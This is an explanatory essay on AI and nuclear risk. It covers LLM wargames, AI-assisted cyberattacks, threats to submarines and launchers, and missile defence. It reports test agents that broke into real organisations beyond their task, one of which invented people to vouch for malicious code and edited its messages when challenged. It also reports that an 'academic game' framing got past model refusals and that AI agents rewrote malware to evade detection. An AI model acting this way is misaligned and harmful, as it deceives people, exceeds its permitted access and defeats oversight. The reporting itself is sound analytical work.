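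Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The scenarios included a struggle over resources, a test of an alliance and a crisis in which both sides feared a first strike.

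Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, and were shown descriptions of the options but not their numerical rank. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

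The table shows how often each model crossed Payne's main thresholds. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting, while strategic weapons are meant for the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Crossed the threshold for threatening a strategic strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
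| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from very few games. The figures in the first column correspond to 12, 11 and 9 out of 14 appearances, if each model's game against itself counts twice. The percentages may also overstate nuclear use. A threat of strategic attack ranks above tactical use on Payne's ladder, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would count as crossing the tactical threshold without using a nuclear weapon. A separate figure of 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, and doesn't measure nuclear use.

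Full strategic war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games because the accident rule escalated its choices, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models, but when the scenario had a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario's story.

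A deadline in these games also differs from the time pressure on a president. The models went through the same three steps each turn, and a deadline only meant that the game was about to end. A losing side had no later turn in which to recover or to face the consequences of a nuclear attack. The result therefore applies more to a leader who sees a last chance to avoid defeat than to one who has seven minutes to think.

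None of the models made a concession, although eight of the 30 options involved conceding something or surrendering. Their most conciliatory move was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender harder for the models than escalation, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game itself could also be a cause, since every game ended with a winner and Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable.

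All the players were language models, so the study can't show whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules. Payne compares the models' behaviour with theories about human leaders, such as Schelling's. That can show whether the models reason as those theories describe, but not whether they are more aggressive than a president or a general.

Later studies have used different tests from Payne's tournament. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only one of two countries had nuclear weapons and a launch would win without retaliation. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds, asked each model to choose the last move, and varied only the language of the prompt. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision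 was presented as a move in an academic game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### From playing a leader to advising one

A model that plays a game to win may recommend something different when real lives are at stake. It may also have learned from novels, histories and strategy books that nuclear crises in stories tend to escalate. A government could also train its own model or instruct a model to be cautious. The rates of nuclear use in Payne's table are therefore poor estimates of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

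The effect of framing is more relevant to a real adviser. A military staff preparing for a crisis would often describe the crisis to a model as an exercise, and the nine-model study suggests that this alone can stop a model from refusing. Payne's results suggest that describing the crisis as a last chance could also change the advice. Whoever wrote the prompt would then influence the recommendation, perhaps without realising it, and the leader might not see the prompt.

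How a model describes its choices also matters, because a leader would read the description. GPT-5.2 called its expanded nuclear campaign "a controlled but decisive matching move". In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. Measured language and admissions of uncertainty therefore don't show that a recommendation is cautious, though a tired president with a few minutes left could easily think they do.

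But the models in Payne's games acted as leaders, not advisers, so the games can't show how often a president would accept a model's recommendation. A better test would give officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their orders. The officials would know the crisis wasn't real, but the experiment would at least measure how much a model can influence the person who decides.

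## Has AI become a serious cyberweapon, and could it reach nuclear command?

Straub's main prediction in 2018 was about cyberattack, not nuclear launch, and he wrote that wide use of AI-powered cyberattacks "may still be some time away". His later merged article, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyberattacks & the Next Cold War*, makes three more specific predictions: an AI attacker blocked at one point will look for another way in without waiting for instructions, one program could replace many human hackers, and people will still have to choose the targets. By late 2026 the first two had largely come true. People have still chosen the targets in most known attacks, but not always in tests.

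### Attacks by states

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

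The hackers ran Claude as a set of agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. People chose the targets, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving what it had found. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

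That estimate is Anthropic's own, based on the volume and timing of requests. The company had little reason to exaggerate how useful its product was to Chinese spies, except perhaps to persuade defenders to buy it too. Claude invented some results, reporting passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check everything.

Later evidence comes from outside Anthropic. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding hackers' logs and victims' source code. Chinese hackers had used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and had begun scouting targets in the United States. DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion,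 Google says* (2026) reports that Google found an AI hacking tool in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector.

A Russian case closely matches Straub's prediction about adaptation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacker, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. His AI agents checked whether security products could detect his malware and, if so, rewrote it until they couldn't. Among other things, he stole the development software for a drone's vision system.

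The most serious allegation is that hackers tied to China breached several American government agencies with an AI tool called Artex. The New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that officials suspected this, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The targets included networks that the CIA and FBI use. China denies the allegation. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* adds that a Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer for cyberdefence, and that it typically tries known flaws that the target hasn't fixed.

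Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* leaves much uncertain. The CIA system was unclassified and analysed open-source intelligence, and the reporting links Artex more directly to intrusions at the FBI's crime database and the Agriculture Department than to the CIA breach. An FBI alert of 13 November describes Artex as a growing threat but doesn't blame China or mention these breaches. Researchers found more than 1,600 exposed Artex control consoles by early November, which is decent evidence that such tools are now common, even if some of the consoles belong to defenders. The breaches are weak evidence that China can enter classified American networks, and none of the reports mentions nuclear networks.

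### Criminals and amateurs

Criminals have used the same methods, mostly to steal data and demand money for it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, an extortion group. One of them broke into a software provider and, in about 34 hours, copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, a hacker went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

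Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search software around the clock and found more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). Some of these may not be real, since Claude had often overstated its findings a year earlier.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were unusual. Anthropic (2026) gives a better idea of the scale by analysing 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That is a small number for a large AI company, but it covers only one company's models and the people it caught. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google also sees criminals and states increasingly automating their attacks. Straub's "some time" was about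 eight years.

### What the models can do in tests

Tests give a better idea than real attacks of what the newest models could do, because hackers have often used older models. Anthropic found no use of its most capable models in the cyberattacks in its 2026 report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

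AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

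Both simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended real one because nobody is watching for intruders, the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. A nuclear command network should be well defended and hard to get into.

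On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, the top level of its own risk scheme (*Path to Astra*). The classification reflects what OpenAI judges the model could do, not what anyone has done with it. Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, give some support to that judgement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular asked the model to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. Astra succeeded in 63 per cent of the tasks Irregular rated easy and 30 per cent of those it rated medium, compared with 14 and 15 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, though Astra still failed more than a third of the easy tasks.

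A company can restrict its own model but can't stop similar ones from spreading. AISI found that two recent downloadable Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI (2026) cautions that downloadable models may take longer to match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

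### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 AI agents also attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests and treated outside systems as a way to solve the problem.

| Who ran the test | When the agents acted | When it came to light | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | The victim disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
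| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Models breached three organisations, and a malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team noticed on 28 July | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; AISI found no resulting harm |

The dates in the first row come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the second row is based on Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR, a research non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

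AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most worrying behaviour in detail. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to vouch for it, and edited its earlier messages when somebody challenged it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within bounds. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

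These conditions make the incidents a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use. But more than one company's models have behaved this way. In a later AISI simulation with OpenAI's filters off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked software suppliers outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

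### How a cyberattack could affect nuclear forces

None of these cases involved a nuclear command system, and no cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a false missile warning or blocked a launch order. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, nevertheless calls nuclear command systems inherently vulnerable, citing their long history of computer errors, radar faults and human mistakes. An attacker could do serious harm without launching a missile.

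One danger is that an intruder could feed false data into a nuclear warning system. In the false alarm of June 1980, officers recognised the error partly because the data made no sense and differed between command posts. A competent intruder would try to make the data consistent. Deceiving the people who use the system is easier than tampering with it. Johnson worries that terrorists or a state's proxies could use faked videos and automated social media accounts to make a government overestimate a threat. This would also make an ordinary false alarm easier to believe.

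An attacker could also cut communications. In October 2010 an equipment fault at an air force base in Wyoming cut off launch crews' normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. Because it was peacetime, the Air Force looked for a fault, but during a crisis the same loss of contact could look like the start of an attack. Broken encryption would be worse, because an enemy might read or forge orders. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned of discoveries at AI companies that threaten encryption, though The Straits Times reports that officials did not consider the risk immediate and widespread. The warning was about encryption in general, and applying it to nuclear codes would be a guess.

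The most plausible route to nuclear war begins with an attack that isn't aimed at nuclear forces. Many sensors and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack, for example, also detect conventional missiles. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton argues that this mixing, which he calls "entanglement", makes escalation more likely.

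Suppose A and B are fighting over their island, and A breaks into B's radar network only to hide its own aircraft. The network also feeds B's nuclear warning centre, so the same access would let A blind B before a nuclear strike. When B finds the intruder, it can't tell A's purpose from the software, because an intruder who is there to spy looks much like one who is there to sabotage until the sabotage begins. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons in response to a significant attack on its nuclear command or warning systems, even a non-nuclear one.

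AI could make this kind of mistake more likely. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people still had to approve access to especially sensitive systems. That safeguard works only if the AI recognises which systems are sensitive, and a radar that also serves nuclear warning may look like any other. An agent that moves through a network in minutes, and sometimes ignores the limits of its task, could enter B's nuclear warning system before anyone in A's government knew it was there.

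### Who did it?

For decades, investigators treated skilled hacking as a sign that a state was responsible. Anthropic's 2026 report argues that this no longer works, because criminals and amateurs can now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team.

In a hypothetical example, state B used to find ten skilled intrusions a year in its military networks. Nine came from state A and one from another attacker, so blaming A was right 90 per cent of the time. AI then lets criminals, amateurs and other states carry out 21 such intrusions a year, while A still carries out nine. Blaming A is now right only 30 per cent of the time, but an officer trained under the old conditions may not have noticed.

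This should make leaders more cautious, since any one intrusion is now weaker evidence of an enemy's plans. But during a crisis they have an obvious suspect and little time. On Blair's timetable, a president has about seven minutes to think. OpenAI needed a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though the operator of an attack should find it easiest to identify. If one country's agents strayed into another's nuclear network, the first country might deny it in good faith, and the second would have no reason to believe the denial.

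Straub's merged article describes a slower path, in which one country steals or deletes another's military data and each round of retaliation does more damage. The slower pace leaves more time to identify the attacker, but each round is another chance to retaliate against the wrong country.

### What protects nuclear systems

Nuclear command networks are generally said to be isolated from the internet, and isolation is a strong defence against everything AI has demonstrated so far. AISI's simulations began with the attacker already inside, so they did not test getting in, which is the step that isolation makes hard. But isolation is never complete, because the systems need new parts, software updates and data from outside. The Stuxnet malware reached isolated Iranian centrifuge controls before 2010, long before attackers had AI agents. Attackers could also get in by compromising software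 suppliers, as agents attempted to do in several of the 2026 incidents.

Old hardware also helps protect nuclear command. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reported in *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* that a system coordinating the country's nuclear forces ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. Few hackers know how such a machine works, and it has no internet connection to exploit. But the Air Force had replaced the disks by 2019 and is modernising much else. AI also makes obscurity less useful. Anthropic reports that AI helped criminals to understand unusual systems quickly, although those systems were online.

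Redundancy is probably the best protection against a false alarm. To fake a convincing attack, an intruder would have to feed matching false data to satellites and radars at the same time. Redundancy also means that a submarine would not lose contact if one communications link were cut. It protects less well against misreading, because a state that finds an intruder in one warning system may panic even if the others still work. Redundancy also helps less when backups share software, because they can fail together.

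Defenders have AI as well. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the 2025 campaign, and AISI notes that recent models have helped defenders find flaws. A military also has the advantage of being able to search its own source code for weaknesses before an enemy gets near it. Fixing those weaknesses takes longer, however, because engineers have to test every change to a nuclear system. Hindustan Times reports that Western officials have warned that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI could themselves cause outages. An outage on a warning network during a crisis would bring back the problem of the silent missiles in Wyoming.

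### What outsiders can check

There is very little public evidence on how secure nuclear command systems are. The closest official audit, the GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), covers American weapons in general. From 2012 to 2017, before attackers had AI agents to help them, military testers found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and controlled it completely within a day. The audit shows that the Pentagon had been building expensive weapons without making them secure, but it doesn't name the weapons, so it can't show whether nuclear command was any better.

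Since 2017, American law has also required a yearly assessment of how well the nuclear command system resists cyberattack. The findings are secret for good reason, since a published list of flaws would help an attacker. Much less is public about the command systems of Russia, China and the other nuclear states.

Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent "fail-safe reviews" of anything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, and she wants those reviews to cover AI. She writes that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the models. A review would at least bring the two groups together, even if the public never saw the results.

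## Could AI make a nuclear arsenal vulnerable to a first strike?

Even if a state protects its command system from every cyberattack, it can't retaliate if an enemy finds and destroys its weapons. Silos can't move, and modern missiles are accurate enough to hit them, so a state that wants to be sure of retaliating hides some of its weapons. Russia and China put missiles on large trucks, which can shelter in tunnels and under bridges. The United States relies heavily on submarines, partly because Americans would object to nuclear missiles being driven around their cities, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

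Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away a rival's ability to launch a second strike. An attacker could locate all the rival's weapons and destroy them at once, disable its command network, or stop its missiles in flight. The attacker could also combine these methods. For example, a missile defence that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

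### Finding a submarine

Seawater blocks radar and most radio signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the water distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter as shipping makes the oceans noisier. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

The argument is that AI could help find submarines by combining many weak clues. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface. A program could compare these traces with sonar recordings and intercepted messages, and find patterns that people would miss. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI could also predict where to search, and that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters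 between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report when a submarine goes through.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan, in which a large constellation of radar satellites would watch for submarine wakes day and night, in any weather. Other satellites would carry lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light. According to Pimpale, some kinds of lidar can detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres. Both kinds of satellite would see a submarine only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow it between sightings.

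Each part of the plan has a weakness. Pimpale acknowledges that moving submarines leave a detectable wake only in certain conditions, and that lidar needs clear weather. Most underwater drones can't operate for long, whereas a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months. A drone also has to report what it finds, which it can't do over long distances without revealing itself.

Fixed sensors don't have to follow a submarine, but a navy would need a great many of them. If each sensor could detect a quiet submarine from 10 km away (an invented figure), it would cover about 314 square kilometres, and covering the world's 360 million square kilometres of ocean would take more than a million sensors. A navy could do without most of these by watching only narrow passages and likely patrol areas. But some of those areas are near the enemy's coast, where the enemy can remove the sensors or tamper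 with them.

The submarine's owner can also deceive the searcher, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" and make military deception more effective.

Two former American officials disagreed on ChinaTalk about whether AI will expose submarines. Pranay Vaddi doesn't think AI is close to making the oceans transparent. Chris McGuire is "profoundly worried" and thinks a vessel hundreds of feet long can't stay hidden from the sensors now coming into use, but he relies on an intuition about progress and doesn't name a method that would work. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who goes through the likely moves and countermoves and expects missile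 submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Stefanick's analysis gives Vaddi's view better support than McGuire offers for his, although a 20-year forecast depends on how fast AI improves.

### Ten submarines

An attacker has to find every submarine, which is much harder than finding most of them. Suppose state B, from the island dispute, carries its 100 sea-based warheads on ten submarines, with ten warheads on each. State A attacks all ten submarines at once and has a probability p of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. (These numbers are also invented.) The chance that A destroys all ten is p¹⁰, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − p¹⁰.

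| Chance of destroying each submarine | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

If A had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, its navy would be better than any in history, but it would still probably face retaliation. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each.

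One surviving submarine may be enough to deter A. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) says that a single nuclear weapon over a city would immediately kill millions of people and injure millions more. B's last submarine would carry ten such weapons, and Winter-Levy says a real one can carry as many as 200. Even a 10 per cent chance of retaliation from that submarine may be more than A would risk for an island. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, said that it took only five per cent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians. He was talking about whether the United States would choose to retaliate, but a leader considering a first strike makes the same kind of bet. The surviving submarine would need an order, or instructions written in advance, so A might gain more by cutting B's communications than by finding one more submarine.

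In practice, whether one submarine survives is linked to whether the others do. The next table keeps the chance of destroying each submarine at 90 per cent and changes only how their losses are linked.

| How the submarines' fates are connected | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that all ten survive |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| A relies on one method, which finds all ten on 90% of days and none on the rest | 10% | 10% |
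| A has nine tracking teams, each of which always destroys its submarine | 100% | 0% |

A shared weakness, such as a pump that makes the same noise on every submarine, would help A destroy them all. But if A relies on that noise, B can save its whole fleet by replacing the pumps. A shortage of trackers, as with the nine teams, has the opposite effect because it guarantees that one submarine escapes. A submarine would also be harder to catch if it were warned when another sank.

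A could estimate the 90 per cent figure in peacetime by practising on one submarine at a time. But A would still not know which row of the table applied, and could find out only by attacking all ten.

### Hitting a truck that keeps moving

A mobile launcher is easier to see than a submarine. Horowitz thinks drones could watch launchers continuously while software combined the results quickly enough to track them in nearly real time. The idea predates the recent success of machine learning. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American project of the late 1980s that tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile launchers. Crewed B-2 bombers would have carried out the plans.

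Even if an attacker can track a launcher perfectly, the launcher can move between being located and being hit. Suppose it can drive at 40 km an hour in any direction. Ten minutes after the attacker's last update, it could be anywhere within 6.7 km, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is less than 6 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the delay.

Geist and Lohn report a RAND model of this problem in which an attacker whose missile took ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. Destroying a hundred launchers would take 300 of the larger warheads. Nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could destroy a launcher with one or two warheads, and conventional weapons might be enough if they were only a few minutes away. Better image recognition would help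 to find the launcher but would not make the missile arrive sooner. A weapon that could find the launcher itself at the end of its flight would reduce the number needed, but Geist and Lohn write that this would require extremely sophisticated guidance.

Vaddi describes a way to shorten the delay by using conventional weapons that already circle over the region and attack as soon as they receive an order. He thinks the United States could then need fewer nuclear weapons, because it might otherwise have to use two or three against one launcher in a forest. But B would see these weapons gathering near its territory and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn warn that the chance to attack might last only minutes, which would also put pressure on the attacker. They see one hopeful consequence: states could make a verifiable agreement not to base such weapons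 within a certain distance of each other's launchers.

### What RAND's experts concluded in 2017

Geist and Lohn's study, which their *Bulletin* article summarised, came out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Each had 15 to 19 participants, including nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials. They generally agreed that AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed about how.

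At the San Francisco workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on AI programs that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed. They argued that machine learning is inherently easy to fool, so states could use fakes to hide their launchers. At the last workshop, near Washington, participants suggested that a threatened state should attack the sensors and communication links rather than the AI itself.

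Geist and Lohn divide the participants into three camps. "Complacents" thought that the data were too poor and the problem too complex even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought that AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or would make states believe that it had. "Subversionists" thought that AI's effect would depend on how easily an enemy could deceive it. Deception could restore a state's trust in its hidden missiles, but it could also encourage an attacker who thought he could fool the other side's warning system.

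The workshops record how specialists reasoned in 2017, but they are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The results on launchers are less out of date, because they depend mostly on flight times and the size of explosions. Geist seems to have become more sceptical. According to the political scientist James Fearon, Geist argued in a 2023 book that no computer could combine sensor data well enough to make a perfect first strike possible.

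### Stopping the missiles that are left

If A destroys nine submarines and the tenth fires, only missile defence can still protect A. Suppose the tenth carries 200 warheads and A's defences have an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through would still be 87 per cent. Against B's ten warheads, it would be only 10 per cent. Missile defence is therefore most useful against a small arsenal, or against a large one that has already suffered a first strike.

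The United States is trying again to build a national missile shield. President Trump's Golden Dome would combine satellites with interceptors on land, at sea and in space. The New Republic reports an expected cost of $185 billion, with a first capability in 2028 and the full system in 2035, though some analysts put the cost near $3.5 trillion. *Missile Defense Reimagined* (2026) describes Golden Dome as the successor to Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, which fell short of its ultimate goal but produced technology that later defences used.

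Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence cheap enough to succeed where Reagan's failed. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, an interceptor might cost $100,000, while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for each missile. Building more missiles would then no longer help the rival.

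Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in his example becomes 100 times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could add cheap decoys.

Even the tenfold cut looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. In the accounts he examines from two American launch companies, research, administration and sales make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI eliminated all of that, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of making and launching the rockets to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that this cost could fall too, because it includes a lot of office work and overpriced components, but he doesn't show that it would fall that far.

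Interceptors in low orbit keep circling the earth, so most of them are out of reach when a missile takes off. A defender has to buy many interceptors to have one in the right place, and even more if an attacker fires many missiles from one area.

### Attacking missiles before launch

Missile defence is easier if fewer missiles take off. "Left of launch" operations are meant to prevent launches through cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic writes that they proved effective against North Korean missile tests during Obama's presidency. That is hard for outsiders to confirm, because new missiles often fail without interference.

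Governments and analysts disagree about whether attacking missiles before launch counts as defence. A 2019 American review of missile defence treated attacks on launchers as part of a single defensive system, along with interceptors and shelters. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this was in effect a first-strike capability. The dispute resumed over Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in an interview that "left of launch counterattacks" would be one of its core components. Russia and China complained in a joint statement that the project ignores the connection between offensive and defensive weapons and encourages the development of ways to destroy missiles before launch.

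Supporters can reply that a president who knew North Korea was about to fire would be foolish to wait, but this is difficult to know. A launcher may leave its garage to prepare to fire, or because a frightened state wants to protect it. Software that treated this movement as a sign of attack would be most likely to raise an alarm when the other side most feared an attack.

The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. The predictions covered many subjects, so the figure doesn't measure how well the software can recognise a coming launch. But a success rate of 78 per cent would be far too low for a disarming strike. If an attacker had a 78 per cent chance of finding each of ten launchers, and each search was independent, it would find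 them all only about 8 per cent of the time. Rhombus also says that its software helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear preparation. If so, the kind of surveillance that can encourage a strike can also help to prevent one.

The New Republic also cites job advertisements for AI engineers to work with US Strategic Command. These show that contractors expect the work to grow, but provide little evidence about whether anyone could find all of Russia's or China's launchers. The combination of strikes before launch and interceptors afterwards is a more realistic threat to a small arsenal such as North Korea's.

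### Could a superintelligent system be outwitted?

Fearon takes on the most extreme version of the threat in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. If we allow AI any power that physics permits, he writes, we can imagine endless threats with no defence, so he asks what such a system would struggle to do. His answer has four main parts:

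1. **Chance.** If a commander chooses a submarine's route or a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence can predict the choice, because the information needed to do so isn't available.
2. **Complexity.** A disarming strike needs thousands of steps to go right, from the sensors to the missiles to the people. If there were 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all would work only 37 per cent of the time. (The numbers are invented, and spare equipment would improve them.)
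3. **No rehearsal.** Nobody can test the whole operation in advance, so even a very good AI couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success.
4. **Other ways to deliver a bomb.** A state that feared for its submarines could hide weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the enemy's country. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders, and Fearon asks why they couldn't do the same with small nuclear devices. The United States, Russia and China could also keep missile submarines in large lakes, where no enemy navy could follow.

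Fearon doubts that cyberattacks would change this, because they would probably disable a rival's forces only temporarily, and the attacker would still have to destroy them. He thinks AI could make retaliation impossible only through something like mind control over the enemy's leaders or officers.

The argument about rehearsal is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on guessing what AI will invent. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe someone who said an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A sensible president would have doubts, and a wrong answer could cost millions of American lives. But a president who had seen the system succeed at everything else might trust it too much.

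Fearon's countermeasures also need time. The attacker Pimpale describes improves faster than its rival can respond, and a new submarine takes years to build. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that a very sudden jump in AI could change their conclusion. A state in a hurry would probably choose the quickest countermeasures, some of which are frightening in themselves. If the United States discovered a Russian bomb hidden in an American port, it would have good reason to think an attack had begun. Fearon recognises that efforts to restore the ability to retaliate could bring new dangers, but he still thinks they would work.

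### Fear without a working first strike

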